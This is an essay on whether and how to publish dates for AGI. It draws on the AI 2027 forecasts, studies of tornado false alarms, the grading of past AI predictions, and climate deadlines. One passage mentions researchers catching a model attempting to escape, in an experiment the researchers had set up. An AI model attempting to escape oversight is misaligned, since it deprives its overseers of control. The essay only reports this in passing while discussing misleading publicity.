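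One reader still found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year. The co-author thought it was fine if the year lay roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. Another defence is that a scenario, like a project plan, is a list of steps and so tends to finish early. A manager who expects a job to take six months may list only four months of work, because he can't say in advance which steps will go wrong.

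That justifies the story better than it justifies the title, because most people who hear a year expect the event to happen that year. In a distribution that Kokotajlo published in early 2026, the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have happened by then. *AI 2028* would have been an accurate title for that distribution in the same sense that *AI 2027* was for the old one.

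Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates, partly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight further shortening in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

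In the subtitle of that update, Lifland and colleagues write that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, looks as if it will happen in 2027 "after all". They are more careful in the text, where they write that the researcher will *likely* arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Directly afterwards, they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and a sceptic will notice how well the date supports that demand. But if they had only wanted an alarming number, they would not have needed to publish several methods of extrapolation, some of which point to mid-2028, or to admit that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that changed their minds.

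Even a sincere early date can have an effect the forecaster doesn't want. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that years of alarm have mainly made the AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be, on promises they have yet to keep. *ai 2027 response followup* makes the more general point that nobody can call a technology dangerous without also making it sound valuable. The legislator described earlier, who believes the warning and votes to subsidise a national champion, is an example. It is hard to tell how much of the companies' power comes from the warnings, since the companies also sell products and advertise them heavily. Marcus still takes the danger seriously, and writes that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time to prepare.

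### Reasons to keep a date back

Some people who expect AGI soon worry that saying so would cause panic. Sociologists who study disasters have found that the public panics much less than officials expect. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of research and concluded that people in disasters rarely lose control and usually help one another. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found far more mutual aid than selfishness. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess were more worried about the authorities, who may expect the public to panic and therefore withhold information that people need.

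These findings are reassuring about crowds in immediate danger, but an AGI date raises a somewhat different fear. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people within fifteen miles left, far more than he had asked, though they did not stampede. When news broke in 2007 that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, its customers queued in an orderly way to withdraw their savings, and each had a sensible reason to be there. An announcement that AGI was two years away could likewise lead many people to sell shares or abandon their degrees without panicking in the sociologists' sense. Whether that would be an overreaction depends on whether the announcement was right.

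A second worry is that publishing an early date helps competitors. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that about five years earlier many people in effective altruism, a movement that supports much work on AI safety, had been wary of discussing short timelines in public because doing so might speed up progress or set off a race. A researcher could withhold her probabilities or only her reasons for them. If she expects AGI soon because she thinks two existing techniques will fit together, a rival could learn what to try from her reasons, but would learn much less from her probabilities alone. One of Taylor's readers therefore proposed that people give their full distribution and say roughly how much of the reasoning behind it they are holding back.

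Outsiders can draw inferences even from a bare conclusion. Another reader gave the example of the Space Shuttle, whose official justification, that it would save money, did not make sense. The Soviets assumed the Americans had a secret use for it, and built a copy to be ready when they found out what it was. There was no secret use, so the Soviets spent a great deal of money on a false inference.

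Secrecy also makes the people who practise it less credible. Others can't distinguish a researcher who says "I expect AGI soon but can't tell you why" from one who has a weak argument. Someone both sides trust, if such a person exists, could examine her reasons and vouch for them. Public discussion will be skewed toward later dates if people who expect AGI soon keep quiet and everyone else speaks freely. Taylor's essay shows how this might happen. She wrote that if she had believed the technical arguments for near-term AGI, she would have written a substantially different essay, "or none at all".

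Brundage argued for saying less about dates, but not for reasons of secrecy. He thought that by 2022 surveys and expert statements had already shown AGI this century to be a serious possibility, and that slightly better ones would not persuade people who still doubted it. He also doubted that accurate forecasts helped much, because he and his colleagues had correctly expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, and this had not helped them prepare that much. He thought most of the necessary work, such as improving risk assessment and starting serious regulation, was the same on any plausible timeline, though he allowed that one year and a hundred years would call for different actions.

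The best objection to this concerns expensive projects. If a safety measure helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending about twice as much on it. A technology that needs thirty years to take effect loses more than half its value if the median forecast puts AGI twenty years away. Brundage agreed that expensive projects were an exception.

Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, thinks the risk has been too high for years and that people enjoy debating timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer. She has watched people give up projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out worse. She thinks the dates frighten newcomers but don't help them decide what to do. She would rather they picked a policy that makes sense on any timeline, such as a pause in frontier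 AI development, and called their representatives.

Elmore's advice works well for people who already agree with her. But a legislator who thinks AGI is fifty years off has little reason to pause anything now, so a campaigner who asks for a pause will eventually have to discuss when the danger might arrive. One of Elmore's critics argued that forecasts with some empirical grounding have led governments to take AGI seriously when they would otherwise have attended to other problems. Elmore accepts that a good estimate can be useful for outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

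### The case for plain speech

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI president Nate Soares argues that people who work on AI, especially AI policy, should say what they actually believe about its dangers. His main argument is that listeners take their cue from the speaker. An official will treat the risk of human extinction as embarrassing if an adviser seems embarrassed to mention it, and is more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious problem. On this view, people who soften their message to stay credible are partly causing the reaction they fear.

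Soares could point to favourable reactions to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including praise from former national security officials. But people who found the message off-putting were unlikely to write an endorsement, so the praise is weak evidence of how a typical official would respond. Candour is also riskier for some people than for others. The head of an institute that has warned of extinction for years loses nothing by doing so again, but a student who hopes to become a government analyst might lose her chance at the job. She can't admit to hiding her views either, since that would do much the same damage.

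Soares is asking for candour about the danger, which doesn't require naming a year. Someone can say "I think this could kill everyone, and I don't know when" and be completely frank. If she does have a date in mind, the argument for giving it is that others can find out she was wrong and correct her if it passes without incident, though she and her allies may lose credibility.

A harder objection is that listeners may misunderstand a candid answer. One critic of *AI 2027* thought most people hear a 10% chance of catastrophe either as "it won't happen", because 10% is small, or as "it will", because catastrophe is so serious. If that is right, a forecaster who truthfully gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028 will leave some of her audience complacent and others terrified. She would do better to also say what she expects in the other 90% of cases and what she thinks people should do in the meantime.

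## The fear of crying wolf

A forecaster loses some credibility when her predicted date passes and the event hasn't happened, and she loses more if she sounded more certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a rough estimate of the loss.

### What a quiet deadline costs

Suppose a campaigner warns that AGI may arrive by the end of 2028. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that she is *calibrated*, meaning that when she gives things a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. He thinks that otherwise she is an alarmist and the true chance is only 2%. Then 2028 ends without AGI.

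If she is an alarmist, there was a 98% chance that the year would pass quietly. If she is calibrated and had said 20%, there was an 80% chance. The listener began evenly split between the two possibilities, so his trust in her falls to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%. If she is calibrated and had said 90%, there would have been only a 10% chance of a quiet year, so his trust would fall to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.98), or about 9%.

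Suppose she next forecasts a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The listener whose trust in her fell to 45% will put the chance at about 24%, while the one whose trust fell to 9% will put it at about 6%.

Cautious warnings also reduce trust if she repeats them. If she gave a 20% chance to each of five deadlines and all five passed uneventfully, the listener's trust would be about 27%, assuming each deadline was a separate test of her judgment. About eleven such deadlines would reduce trust as much as a single uneventful one to which she gave 90%.

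The calculation uses the probability the listener heard, which may not be the one the speaker meant. If she says that AGI "could" come by 2028, meaning a 20% chance, and he remembers her saying that it would, she will lose credibility with him if it doesn't.

Wanting to stay credible can also tempt her to understate the danger. Suppose she believes the probability is 90%. If she reports 90%, she can expect the listener's trust to end up at 89% on average, because she will probably be proved right. If she reports 60%, she can expect it to end up at 90%, because she loses less trust in the unlikely case that nothing happens. The gain is tiny, but it makes the fear of crying wolf a motive for strategic reporting.

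### When a warning is worth giving

Weather researchers use a *cost-loss model* to decide how likely an event must be before anyone should warn about it. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above C/L. Someone who waits for a higher probability will raise fewer false alarms but miss more events.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, built an experiment around this model. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights, 18 of which were freezing. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the probability of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised them when to salt, and LeClerc varied how high the probability had to be before it recommended salting. The table shows what would have happened to someone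 who always followed the advice.

| Advises salting from | Warnings | False alarms | Missed freezes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Under the cheapest policy, 64% of warnings were false alarms. Waiting for a 40% chance would have cut the false alarms from 29 to 8, but the extra frozen roads would have added $15,000 to the cost.

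An early AGI date can be a good warning in the same way. If a law costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth passing when that harm has a 5% chance of happening. A campaigner who asks for such laws at that probability will seem wrong nineteen times out of twenty.

The model is much harder to apply to AGI than to icy roads because nobody knows the costs and losses. The precaution may be only partly effective, and if the law would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 10%. People also have different thresholds. A legislator might fund a small team to test AI models at a probability that should not persuade a student to abandon her degree. A forecaster who just tells everybody to prepare applies her own threshold to both of them, whereas giving a probability would let them decide for themselves.

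### Tornadoes and icy roads

Meteorologists have worried about crying wolf for decades, with some reason. *Tornadoes, Social science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele et al., 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings in the United States over a five-year period were false alarms. But most of the older studies it reviews, on tornadoes, hurricanes and floods, found that false alarms did not make people ignore later warnings.

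The first strong evidence on the other side came from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas where different shares of the warnings had been false. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily, because the harm from more false alarms would offset the benefit of detecting more tornadoes. Warning less readily would not help either. When the service began issuing shorter warnings in 2012, false alarms became less common, but it missed substantially more tornadoes, and its overall skill hardly changed.

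Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard a warning, so Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. People who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. Survey answers may be a poor guide to what people would do in a real one.

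Trainor and colleagues studied something closer to real behaviour. They telephoned 804 people, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had done. In counties where a higher share of warnings had been false, people were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with roughly 18% lower odds of taking action. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the researchers urge considerable caution about the result.

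About 65% of the people they interviewed said that false alarms were very rare in their area, although in most of these areas more than half the warnings had been false. The actual rate of false alarms predicted what people did, but their impression of it did not. It is hard to see how false alarms could have put off people who hadn't noticed them, so something else about those counties may explain the difference in behavior.

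A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual rate of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

Even so, false alarms probably mattered in some disasters. A tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, despite timely warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent.

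Laboratory experiments can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reported how 354 students made road-salting decisions. Those who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. But raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 of the 29 false alarms, didn't significantly change how well students decided or how often they followed the advice. In every group, between 53% and 68% of the warnings were false alarms, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they are rare.

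Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more. Among those who got advice at the 20% threshold, it cut the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. It also made them follow the advice more often. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar game in which probabilities persuaded more people to take a precaution than flat recommendations did, because the recommendations conveyed false certainty. A forecast that gave both a probability and a recommendation captured most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the risk figures had led to the recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the figures.

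But a probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In an earlier version of the salting task, the threshold for salting was 17%. When the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, students who saw that number salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. LeClerc found that explicit advice was useful in just these cases. A forecaster who thinks a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 is enough to justify a particular law should therefore give the number and say that it is high enough.

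It's hard to know how much of this applies to AGI. People in Alabama hear many tornado warnings and can soon check whether a tornado came. A legislator may hear only a handful of AGI dates in her career, each from a different person using a different definition, and may blame all of those people when one date turns out to be wrong. First impressions may also matter a lot. In another of LeClerc's experiments, students who first saw a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

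### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, worried in 2023 that campaigners had succeeded too soon. Prominent AI scientists and chief executives had signed warnings about extinction, and political leaders had promised to examine them. He thought that AI dangerous enough to justify those warnings was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, he feared, people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly". He worried that politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be hard to persuade again, just as the danger was becoming real.

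He advised saying openly that nobody knew when such AI would come and that it might well take more than a decade, but that it could come sooner and preparing would take a long time anyway. He also told campaigners not to gloat about winning the public debate, because they might lose it again within five years.

One reader replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would feel misled, even if the most dangerous systems were still decades off. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected instead that people would enjoy using AI, see little harm from it, and complain that the doomers had delayed something wonderful.

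The first reader has been right so far about how impressive AI would be, and this affects how much trust a missed deadline loses. Suppose that 2028 ends without AGI, but the listener thinks the progress AI has made was three times as likely if the campaigner is calibrated as if she is an alarmist. If she had said 20%, his trust would rise to about 71% instead of falling to 45%. If she had said 90%, it would still fall, but to 23% instead of 9%. Such progress helps someone who predicted powerful AI more than someone who predicted a disaster. If AI becomes very capable and nothing terrible happens, the second reader's fear could still come true.

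By late 2024, some people thought campaigners had lost credibility. At a conference that December, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said people were discounting campaigners' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The critics had not cited any failed predictions, so an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody supplied one that met this standard.

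Some of the supposed examples were not predictions of catastrophe by a date that has passed. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. OpenAI delayed the release of its early model GPT-2 because it feared misinformation and other everyday misuse, and did not claim that the model would end the world.

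The advocate did find things that made the accusation understandable. In 2023, The Future Society, a policy non-profit, had proposed strict rules for a class of models that it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The threshold for this class was an amount of training computation that some publicly released models had already exceeded. Proposing to regulate a model is not the same as predicting that it will be catastrophic, since even a small risk can be worth regulating. But someone who hears that a model may be too dangerous to release, and then sees it on sale with no ill effects, is unlikely to care about the distinction.

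That is my main doubt about the advocate's standard as a test of credibility, because listeners don't need a dated prediction to feel misled.

 

When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, but 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. A few said the forecasters had lied to them. In the AI debate, one reader complained about a popular social media account whose post implied that researchers had caught a model trying to escape in the wild, when the attempt had happened in an experiment the researchers had set up. Others disagreed about whether the post was misleading, but either way it would not appear in a count of failed predictions.

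The advocate accepted that the AI safety community will have cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most. Until then, the advocate wanted campaigners to stress their uncertainty and name fewer specific dates. A reader objected that hedged language doesn't produce urgent political action, and that only technical people would hold overconfidence against campaigners. The salting experiments suggest that ordinary people respond well to probabilities, but the participants were students managing a salt budget, and senators may respond differently. The same reader put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90% and was willing to look foolish if it didn't happen. If he believes that number, he is right to say it, even though he would lose most of his credibility if doom didn't come.

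### The alarms that came too late

Forecasters can also lose credibility by failing to expect something that happens. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months would have done well.

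| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

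Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

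Todd has some stake in this verdict, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he lists his own mistakes and admits that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now.

The best-known predictions have a worse record, and they tend to err in the opposite direction, by expecting too much. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public claims about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four had failed. These included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five is a very small sample,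 and selecting loud claims favors bold ones. Still, these failures may explain why people think AI is overhyped when most forecasters expected too little, since people remember a famous person's missed date but few have seen the median answer to a survey.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks make progress look faster than it is. He compared benchmark extrapolations of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If he is right, a forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may have been much less wrong about how soon AI will do a researcher's job.

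An older tournament allows a fairer comparison, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 169 experts and superforecasters who made predictions in 2022. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally and judged by that question alone should now be about 79% confident in the experts.

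The same forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about new inventions. They predicted that machines would capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate.

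## Climate deadlines and cautious climate scientists

Environmental campaigners have predicted disaster by specific dates since at least 1970, while some climate scientists complain that their colleagues play down the danger. Enough time has passed for researchers to check the campaigners' dates and the scientists' complaint against events, which nobody can yet do for most AGI forecasts.

### How 2030 became a deadline

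In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, published a special report on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The report concluded that warming was likely to reach that level between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Within months, activists were telling the public that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe.

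Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced how this happened. In a 1992 treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but didn't define the term. From the mid-1990s, scientists and negotiators increasingly expressed the danger as a temperature, at first 2°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C as an alternative. By then, researchers had found that peak warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. This let them convert a temperature into a *carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit before reaching it. The last step was to convert the budget into time. From observed warming, the IPCC estimated a likely range of 12 to 34 years from 2018, and the *Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".

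The headline used only the early end of the range. IPCC authors use "likely" for a probability above 66%, so if the remaining probability was split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030 was at most about one in six. The headline also presented the year in which the world might pass 1.5°C as the last year for avoiding catastrophe, which the IPCC had not claimed. The slogan was plausible because the report also used 2030 as a benchmark for emissions. In the pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by that year. Missing that benchmark would make the 1.5°C target much harder to reach, but people could still limit the damage.

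The Nation's *Apocalyptic Climate Reporting Completely Misses the Point* similarly criticized press coverage of the report for dwelling on doom and obscuring how much people could still do.

### Arguments over deadlines

Asayama and colleagues point out that governments can move a climate deadline. Cutting emissions slows the countdown, as campaigners intend, but there are easier ways to gain time. Governments could let the temperature overshoot 1.5°C and set a deadline only for bringing it back down. They could also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, known as solar geoengineering, without cutting emissions at all. Someone would then have to remove a great deal of carbon dioxide later, or keep up the geoengineering indefinitely. Psychologists have found that people short of time or other resources concentrate harder on the immediate problem but tend to borrow too much from the future.

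The same authors fear that others will exploit talk of an emergency, perhaps to justify authoritarian government. They also expect a deadline to alienate anyone who isn't already worried, and to discredit climate science if the date passes without a disaster. Harm from climate change is more likely to come gradually and intermittently than all at once. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the twelve-year slogan openly, because its silence looked like agreement.

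These are predictions about politics, and the article offers little evidence that deadlines have had these effects. It also concedes the main argument for deadlines, which is that most people feel little urgency about a temperature or a quantity of carbon, but everyone understands running out of time. It cites the youth climate movement as evidence that the deadline may have helped. That evidence isn't strong either, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike two months before the IPCC published its report.

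The economist Gernot Wagner (2019), in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right", because twelve years is both an eternity and very soon. Another argument for near dates is that distant ones make it easy to postpone action. According to Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations*, Joeri Rogelj and his colleagues found that strategies aimed at the year 2100 could allow dangerous warming in the next few decades and rely on removing the carbon afterwards. Governments can therefore delay under a distant target as well as a near one, but a near one lets voters see sooner whether they have missed it.

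Several near-term climate deadlines have already passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. On the essay's third anniversary, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen now. A later IPCC report prompted the slogan "now or never", and Harvey wrote in *IPCC report* that emissions had to peak by 2025 for a chance of staying within 1.5°C.

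The essay's warning was conditional, so it would not be false just because civilisation survived 2020. But a sceptic can easily see one deadline that keeps moving, and someone who remembers only "three years" will judge the warning as a failed prediction of disaster.

### Seventy-nine forecasts of apocalypse

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate-caused catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs.

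Forecasts that left out uncertainty also tended to get more search results. This may be because certainty attracts attention, but Prince Charles, who made more than one forecast in the collection, is famous enough to get many search results even if he expresses uncertainty. Either way, the public will probably hear most often from people who express the least uncertainty.

The failure of all 48 expired forecasts is less damning than it sounds. As Rode points out, people can only ever observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be around to record a success. This reasoning doesn't apply to Prince Charles's repeated predictions of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if nobody acted, since people would survive to notice the collapse.

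The 11 forecasts made before 2000 predicted an apocalypse in 22 years on average, and the 68 later ones predicted it in 21, so the researchers concluded that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. But individual forecasts varied a lot. At least 37 of the later ones had expired by the end of 2020, so more than half of that group must have predicted an apocalypse within 20 years.

Fischbeck compares these forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. But counting failed forecasts can't measure how much they reduced trust, and studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Fischbeck and Rode recommend "thinking small", which means regularly making modest, short-term predictions with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how much to trust the forecaster.

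### Scientists who say less than they fear

James Hansen, a NASA climate modeller, thought scientists' caution was a greater danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalled a court case in which he had said the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the car manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed in public. Hansen couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with scientists who studied the ice.

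Hansen used the term *scientific reticence* for a tendency to understate alarming findings for fear of seeming to exaggerate. In his experience, journals more readily accepted papers full of caveats. When John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, the scientists who called him alarmist seemed to gain authority. Hansen lost promised government funding after publishing a paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. Jessica Taylor made the opposite claim about AI, that alarming dates brought in money. Hansen admitted that he could not prove reticence existed.

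Hansen's best evidence is a report from a 1989 conference, held the year after he told Congress that warming caused by human activity had begun. Participants told a journalist that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot. They were bothered that he was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say" themselves.

The sea-level dispute was about rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the IPCC left out of its 2007 projections because it did not think it could estimate them. Newspapers took the projected rise of 18–59 cm this century for a complete forecast and reported that the danger had shrunk. Hansen offered a rough alternative. If melting ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, the total would reach about 5 metres by 2095.

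That total depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the contribution doubled every twenty years instead, the same calculation would give about half a metre. Hansen conceded that he couldn't prove his choice was accurate, but was confident that it was far better than assuming a constant rate. In a discussion on the climate science blog RealClimate (2008), researchers agreed that it was reasonable to consider very high rates, but objected to projecting them before anyone had properly tested the idea.

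### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". On this view, scientists would rather be caught underestimating a danger than exaggerating it.

One of their cases shows how scientists can learn this lesson from a false alarm. In January 1992, NASA scientists found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the hole did not form. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to advance an environmental agenda, and even a scientist at another government agency implied that this was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011,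 after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic ozone hole did appear.

The other main case that Brysse and colleagues discuss is the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection, which assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing much as they already were. The IPCC could instead have used the existing ice-sheet models with warnings attached, given several rough estimates, or called its total a probable lower bound. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors defended the choice as the best judgment possible at the time, which it may have been. But it left out the most alarming process, faster ice flow, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups who must reach a consensus are more prone to such choices than individuals are.

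Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were "actually worse than those in the report". If he is right, some IPCC projections were strategically reassuring, meant to protect the panel's credibility.

Political attacks could explain much of this, but Brysse and colleagues found a similar attitude where no industry had a stake. In the 1980s and 1990s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational. The researchers think scientists see restraint as part of how they should behave.

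The climatologist Stephen Schneider was unusually open about this conflict. Critics often quote his remark that scientists have to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. They tend to leave out that he also said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and that he hoped this meant being both.

### Did the projections run low?

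If scientists understate dangers, their projections should fall short of what happens, as sea-level projections often have. Brysse and colleagues cite a comparison of the IPCC's 2001 projection, a rise of less than 2 mm a year, with the actual rise of 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than models had projected. Temperature projections have been more accurate. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, and the next three were about right.

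The longest check is more favourable to the IPCC. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison of the panel's 1996 projection with thirty years of satellite measurements. The panel had expected a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose 9 cm. But it had underestimated melting from the ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so its total was close partly because it had overestimated other contributions. A study summarised in ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) warns that models still can't adequately represent some ice-sheet processes, and that projections may therefore be too low.

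Missing physics can make a projection low even when scientists aren't reticent, so these results fit the least-drama theory but don't establish it. Recent evidence also points to exaggeration later, when findings are summarised and reported. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC technical summaries, the shorter summaries for policymakers, and newspapers. The policymakers' summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the technical findings, and newspapers leaned further. Both mostly did this by emphasising the higher figures in a range, while staying within what the IPCC considers scientifically acceptable.

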